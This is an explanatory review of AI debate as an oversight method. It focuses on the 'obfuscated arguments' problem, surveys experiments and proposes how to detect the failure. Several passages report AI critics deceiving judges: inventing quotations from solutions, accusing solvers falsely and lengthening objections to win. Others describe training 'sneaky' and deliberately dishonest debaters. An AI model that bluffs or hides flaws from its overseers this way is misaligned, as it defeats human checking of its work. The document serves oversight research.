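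People also judge better with two opposing experts than with one, at least on some disputed facts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people assess claims about COVID-19 with the help of GPT-4o, which could cite sources. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy, over 448 sessions of each. These figures don't show which flaws the debaters found, so they can't explain why almost a third of verdicts after debate were wrong.

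### Wrong answers that the critic accepted

In the code and grid debates, critics missed many flaws. Elasky and colleagues counted how often each critic agreed with a wrong answer and how often it objected to a right one. Their counts give these rates:

| Critic | Task | Wrong answers it accepted | Right answers it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grids | 22% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Grids | 51% | 3% |
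| Qwen3.5-122B | Code | 27% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Code | 53% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 37% | 16% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge wrongly accepted about as many answers as the critic did. Most of the remaining mistakes in those pairings probably began with the critic missing the flaw, which is the kind of failure an obfuscated argument would cause.

But these critics had said that the answer was right. In at least 85% of the misses the researchers reviewed, the critic had checked the answer against the proposer's reading of the problem instead of the problem itself. With a grid puzzle, for example, it might accept the proposer's rule and check only that the proposer had applied it correctly. The proposer was trying to solve the problem and had usually made an honest mistake. Nobody had built an argument to hide a flaw, and the critic did not know there was one.

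The format also gave nobody a reason to hide a flaw. The proposer could choose any answer and did best by getting it right, while the critic did best by judging it correctly. Elasky and colleagues write that the concern about obfuscated arguments "does not directly apply" to their protocol, because its structure differs from the one in the theoretical work. The lack of a dishonest debater seems more important, since OpenAI's team had also used obfuscated arguments in free-text debates with no formal structure.

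With code and grid puzzles, a critic who knows that an answer is wrong can also usually show it. A critic generally discovers that a program is wrong by finding an input on which it fails, and the judge needs only that input, not the location of the bug. With a grid, one square that breaks the rule is enough. An experienced reviewer may distrust a badly organized program without having found a failing input, as in Brown-Cohen and Irving's example of the giant function. None of the debates that Elasky and colleagues describe in detail includes a critic in that position.

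### Mathematics, where a critic may know more than it can show

Mathematics is different because someone can solve a problem independently, get a different answer and still not see where the first solution went wrong. Barnes was in much the same position in the debate about the two water pipes.

Elasky and colleagues tried some debates on mathematics but left the subject out of their main experiments, because a correct answer did not mean the reasoning was correct. In one debate about dividing candy among 25 students, the proposer gave the wrong answer, 300. The critic checked the arithmetic and called the derivation sound, but never questioned the proposer's interpretation of the problem. In another debate, the final answer was correct, but the critic accepted the most important step without checking it.

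In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe another attempt using olympiad problems from the previous few months, which the models were unlikely to have memorized. The models still reached correct answers through steps that made no sense. A critic who exposes such a step is right about the argument, but the critique is counted as an error because the scoring considers only the final answer.

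In their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems similar to those in a well-known American competition. One model played both the solver and the critic, and the critic gained whatever the solver lost. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when the researchers trained it with the answer key. The critic's larger benefit was to keep accuracy near its peak, instead of falling, as training continued.

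In these debates, the honest side was often a solver with a correct answer, facing a critic that had an incentive to raise a false objection. Without a word limit, the critic's objections grew longer until it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to bluff, inventing quotations from the solution and accusing the solver of misreading the question. The flaws in these objections were not hard to find, since anyone can expose an invented quotation by looking at the solution, but the judge failed to check. Although the solver's replies were full of capital letters and accusations, letting it reply brought accuracy almost back to the level with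 the stronger judge.

One set of instructions for the critic came close to describing the obfuscated arguments problem from 2020. It told a critic who could not find an error not to concede, because "isolating the mistake is difficult", and to direct the judge to the part of the solution that most needed checking. Another set told the critic to confirm correct solutions. After training, critics behaved the same way under both sets. They attacked skipped steps and quibbled over the wording of the problem whether or not the solution was right, so an objection no longer showed that the critic had found an error.

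Kenton and colleagues came closest to isolating the 2020 failure in a separate test, in which they stopped training the solver and used the answer key to train only the critic. The critic learned to tell whether a solution's answer was right reasonably well when they rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict.

The critic could therefore learn to recognize wrong answers more easily than it could learn to convince the judge that they were wrong. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was reluctant to change its mind. The critic may also have sometimes known that an answer was wrong, perhaps from solving the problem itself, but been unable to find the mistake in the solution. That seems less likely to be the main cause, because the solutions were short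 enough to check line by line and the critic also had to persuade the judge to accept right answers. Kenton and colleagues did not analyse the transcripts from this test in detail, so their results do not show which explanation is correct.

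## What an experiment would need in order to detect the failure

No published debate between language models contains a clear case of an obfuscated argument. This is reassuring only to the extent that the experiments could have revealed one. In 2025 Irving judged that later studies of debate and similar methods had too little statistical power, so they would probably have missed the problem even if it was there. Irving thought researchers had done too little work on the details as a result.

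### Why accuracy is a poor detector

Suppose 5% of questions allow an obfuscated argument, and the dishonest side wins every debate about them. The judge's accuracy then falls by at most five percentage points. If a study runs 200 debates and judges are right in 80% of them, the margin of error is about ±5.5 points, which is larger than that drop.

A researcher could compare debates in which the dishonest side can use obfuscated arguments with debates in which it cannot. The table shows how many debates of each kind the researcher would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The calculation assumes that, without obfuscated arguments, judges would do as well on the affected questions as on the rest.

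| Accuracy without obfuscation | Accuracy with obfuscation | Debates needed in each set |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | About 1,680 |
| 90% | 85.5% | About 830 |
| 95% | 90.3% | About 470 |
| 99% | 94.1% | About 210 |

A few extra mistakes are hard to notice when judges already make many for other reasons. This is one argument for the approach Barnes preferred in the 2025 exchange with Irving, which was to have well-trained, well-informed judges engage deeply with each debate and to test whether they reach the right answer with very high reliability. A study that tries to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin needs many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving agreed, and thought that a high standard, like the 90% target at OpenAI, had distinguished the early experiments from some later ones.

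The 2026 trial by Carro and colleagues shows the trade-off. They collected 507 human decisions over five experiments and gave each debater 300 words in total. That was enough to show that debate improved people's judgements, but a debater making a 30-step argument would have had ten words for each step.

Debates between models can be expensive too. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* covered 28 questions, and each took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500. Adding a round with 20 replies to every rebuttal would raise this to over a million calls and roughly $10,000 per question, at the same price per call. The sample was also too small to show whether minor gains from a better critic were real. If 5% of questions allow obfuscation, a random sample of 28 has a 24% chance of including none of them.

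Comparing debate with a baseline is still useful. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael argues that if debate beats consultancy, this is evidence that developers should use debate for hard tasks. A baseline also helps readers interpret raw accuracy, which means little without knowing how hard the questions were. But the comparison does not explain the mistakes that remain, and a larger sample cannot help if none of the questions leaves room for obfuscation. More debates about short stories, for example, would mostly confirm that debaters can look things up in the text.

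### Long arguments with very few flaws

The arguments in a test need to contain very few flaws. If one step in a 1,024-step argument is false, checking ten steps at random will find it about 1% of the time. If 100 steps are false, ten checks will find at least one of them about 64% of the time. A model told to write a long, misleading argument may well make 100 mistakes, and an opponent who exposes one of them has not overcome an obfuscated argument.

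The number of errors needed to overturn the conclusion also matters. Li and colleagues consider a claim that is justified if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose that fewer than half of 99 papers do. If the dishonest debater says that 66 do, at least 17 of those are misdescribed, and checking ten of the 66 at random will expose one about 96% of the time. If the debater says that 50 do, only one may be misdescribed, and checking ten of the 50 then has a 20% chance of finding it.

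Li and colleagues' new protocol lets the opponent win by showing that an argument is fragile, meaning too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues there. Honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, and this guarantee applies to each question separately, unlike the one for prover-estimator debate. Li and colleagues expect the new protocol to be easier to train, but they report no experiments. A trial should include both sturdy and fragile arguments, because the protocol also rejects a true claim if its only argument is fragile.

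Recursion would make long arguments affordable. In a debate ten levels deep, the debaters write out only ten of the 1,023 splits in the full tree. Researchers could have a model fill in the rest afterwards and look for the flaw. This would cost about $10 per argument at about one cent per call, roughly the price in the best-of-n experiment. Paying experts to check the leaves would cost far more.

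### Questions both debaters can answer

Both debaters have to know that the conclusion is false. Otherwise, an honest debater who finds no flaw may believe the wrong answer, as the critics did in the code and grid debates that Elasky's team ran. Before assigning sides, researchers can ask each model every question many times and keep only the questions that each model reliably answers correctly. The judge should do badly on the same questions, and neither debater should know which step of the argument is wrong.

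Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a factoring example that suggests how to make such questions. An experimenter multiplies two large secret primes and gives the debaters only the product, which both can quickly tell is not prime. If the dishonest debater divides the numbers from 2 to the product's square root into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor, exactly one of those claims is false, and only the experimenter knows which.

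These questions would be a good test of whether an experiment can detect the failure at all. They would not show how often it happens in ordinary subjects, and Barnes and Christiano thought judges could learn to distrust arguments of this form. A study would also need questions from subjects like physics, where several experts might have to search the whole argument tree to find the flaw, with far more time than the debaters had.

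In its 2025 research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) raised a similar concern about "sandwiching", a test of whether a non-expert with AI help can match an expert. It warned that tasks people can easily supervise may be unusually favourable to a method and hide the ways it would fail on harder tasks.

### A debater who tries to hide the flaw

In most experiments so far, researchers told a model to defend a wrong answer and, at most, selected or trained it to be persuasive. A short, confident speech with a misleading quotation may be the easiest way to persuade a judge, so these experiments don't particularly push the model to discover obfuscation. A better test would give the model the 2020 recipe, or reward it for arguments whose flaw the opponent cannot identify.

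*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that offers a partial precedent. Researchers trained a "sneaky" model to write wrong but convincing solutions to school mathematics problems, while a second model learned to catch them. Those solutions were short, so a checker could read every step.

Separate teams would also help. UK AISI suggests that a "red team" train bad behaviour into a model by any method within a computing budget, and that other researchers try to correct the model without knowing what the red team did. For debate, the red team could train the dishonest debater, and a second team could choose the rules and train the honest one. OpenAI's physics tests had no such separation.

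Human debaters could play the dishonest side, but if they failed to win with obfuscated arguments, that would not show that models would fail too. In 2020, when a reader asked about further tests, the OpenAI team replied that models might be able to use this strategy even if people are not naturally good at it.

### Recording whether the honest debater can find the flaw

A wrong verdict has several possible causes, and most studies recorded too little to tell them apart. Recchia and colleagues note that a judge may also reject a bad solution because of a mistaken objection, which a score based only on the verdict counts as a success. If accuracy falls on harder questions, such a score also cannot show whether judges are having more trouble following the debates or debaters are using more bad arguments.

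The *FindTheFlaws* collection is the closest published resource for such an experiment. It contains long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Experts either confirmed each solution or marked its specific errors, so researchers can check whether a debater found or overlooked a real error. But experts were able to find these errors, and the collection was not built to include flaws that nobody in the debate can locate.

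To identify obfuscation, researchers would have to ask the honest debater privately, before the verdict, whether the conclusion is false and which step is wrong. They could then sort the debates that the honest side loses:

| Does the honest debater know the conclusion is false? | Who can find the false step? | Cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| No | Anyone or no one | The debater believed the wrong answer |
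| Yes | The honest debater | A poor explanation or a mistake by the judge |
| Yes | Another expert with the same time and information | The debater missed a flaw it could have found |
| Yes | Neither debater, nor another expert with the same time and information | An obfuscated argument |

The debater needs to reason privately before it objects. In the best-of-n experiment, the researchers turned off the model's private reasoning to save money. The critic often claimed several flaws, found they were not flaws, and only then identified a real one. By then, the researchers write, the judge would be very suspicious of the critic.

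Researchers who know where the false leaf is can also measure how good the debater's hunches are by starting the debater at any fork above that leaf and recording which branch it picks. With 200 such choices, the margin of error for a debater that is guessing is about ±7 points, which is small enough to distinguish guessing from hunches that are right 75% of the time. Researchers would therefore learn much more about obfuscation from these choices than from 200 verdicts.

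### Honest arguments of the same length

A judge could pass a test made up only of obfuscated arguments by rejecting every long argument, so the experiment needs to pair each one with an honest argument of the same length that also depends on every step. The dishonest debater should be allowed to claim that the honest argument contains a flaw somewhere. Researchers can then count both the false claims the judge accepts and the true claims the judge rejects.

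The two arguments must also look alike. Before any debate, researchers could show people both arguments and ask which is honest. If people usually pick correctly, the writing style may be revealing the answer, and the experiment will underestimate the problem.

Another honest argument for the same answer might be sturdier. Pfau proposed studying how often debaters can find sturdy arguments, using questions of the form "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" Only the debaters, not the judge, can see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater may describe a different proof that is correct but uses less common methods. The honest debater then has to argue about what makes a proof natural or clear, which Pfau calls "research taste".

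These "proof advice" questions stand in for research advice, where a model may have good judgement but no step-by-step argument for it. The experimenters can easily check the answers because they have the textbook. The rules would presumably have to forbid quoting the proof, because a verified quotation could settle the question at once. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like here. The questions would therefore test whether true answers have robust arguments, but not whether a dishonest debater can hide a flaw.

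### Cross-examining a saved copy

An experiment also has to prevent simpler ways of cheating, such as being vague. Cross-examination would remove much of this vagueness and is far easier to do with models than with people.

A language model's reply depends on its trained weights, the text in its input and some randomness in how the program picks words. So an experimenter can question a debater as it was in round three by deleting everything after that round from the input and adding the question. If the experimenter repeats the question in separate runs, no run can access the others' answers.

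A person asked again would remember the first answer and probably repeat it. People also cannot forget the later rounds of a debate. A teammate who stops reading at round three avoids this problem, but may honestly interpret the original statement differently. A contradiction between teammates is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than a contradiction between two copies of one model.

To make a true copy, the experimenter must use the same version of the model and restore any private notes it had written before making the statement. Without those notes, the copy might have no record of which meaning was intended, and an honest debater could seem inconsistent.

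At every fork, researchers can also ask a copy of the honest debater where it thinks the flaw is, without affecting the debate. They can rerun a debate several times from the same point, with and without cross-examination, so that differences between questions do not affect the comparison. They could ask a copy of the dishonest debater about the flaw too, but a model trained to deceive might not answer truthfully.

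### What the Alignment Project asked for

UK AISI's 2025 agenda asks whether obfuscated arguments "actually emerge as predicted". Its Alignment Project, a research fund launched that year with other governments, companies and charities, turned this into specific requests:

- UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* includes a request for a dataset of debate questions on which a dishonest system could successfully use obfuscated arguments.
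- UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists three human experiments: an attempt to replicate the benefit of cross-examination, a trial of prover-estimator debate, and a test of how much small changes affect the outcome of a procedure.
- UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* asks whether a new protocol could restore counterarguments and cross-examination to prover-estimator debate while still avoiding obfuscation. It also asks how to test whether pieces of evidence are independent.

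After their own attempt to train models for prover-estimator debate failed, Guan and Hou recommended testing for obfuscation last. They would first make sure that the judge's answers are consistent, that subclaims relate to the claims they support, and that the estimator gives accurate probabilities. They would then try deep trees with hidden flaws and measure how often the debaters reveal those flaws. This order makes sense because a debater that cannot write a relevant subclaim cannot build an obfuscated argument.

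The fund received more than 800 applications and awarded £27 million to its first 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026). The announcement describes three of the projects, none of which involves a dataset of obfuscated arguments. The institute planned to open another round in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later listed applications as closed and a similar programme that year as unlikely. By late 2026, nobody appeared to have published the dataset the institute asked for, or an experiment that met all of these requirements.
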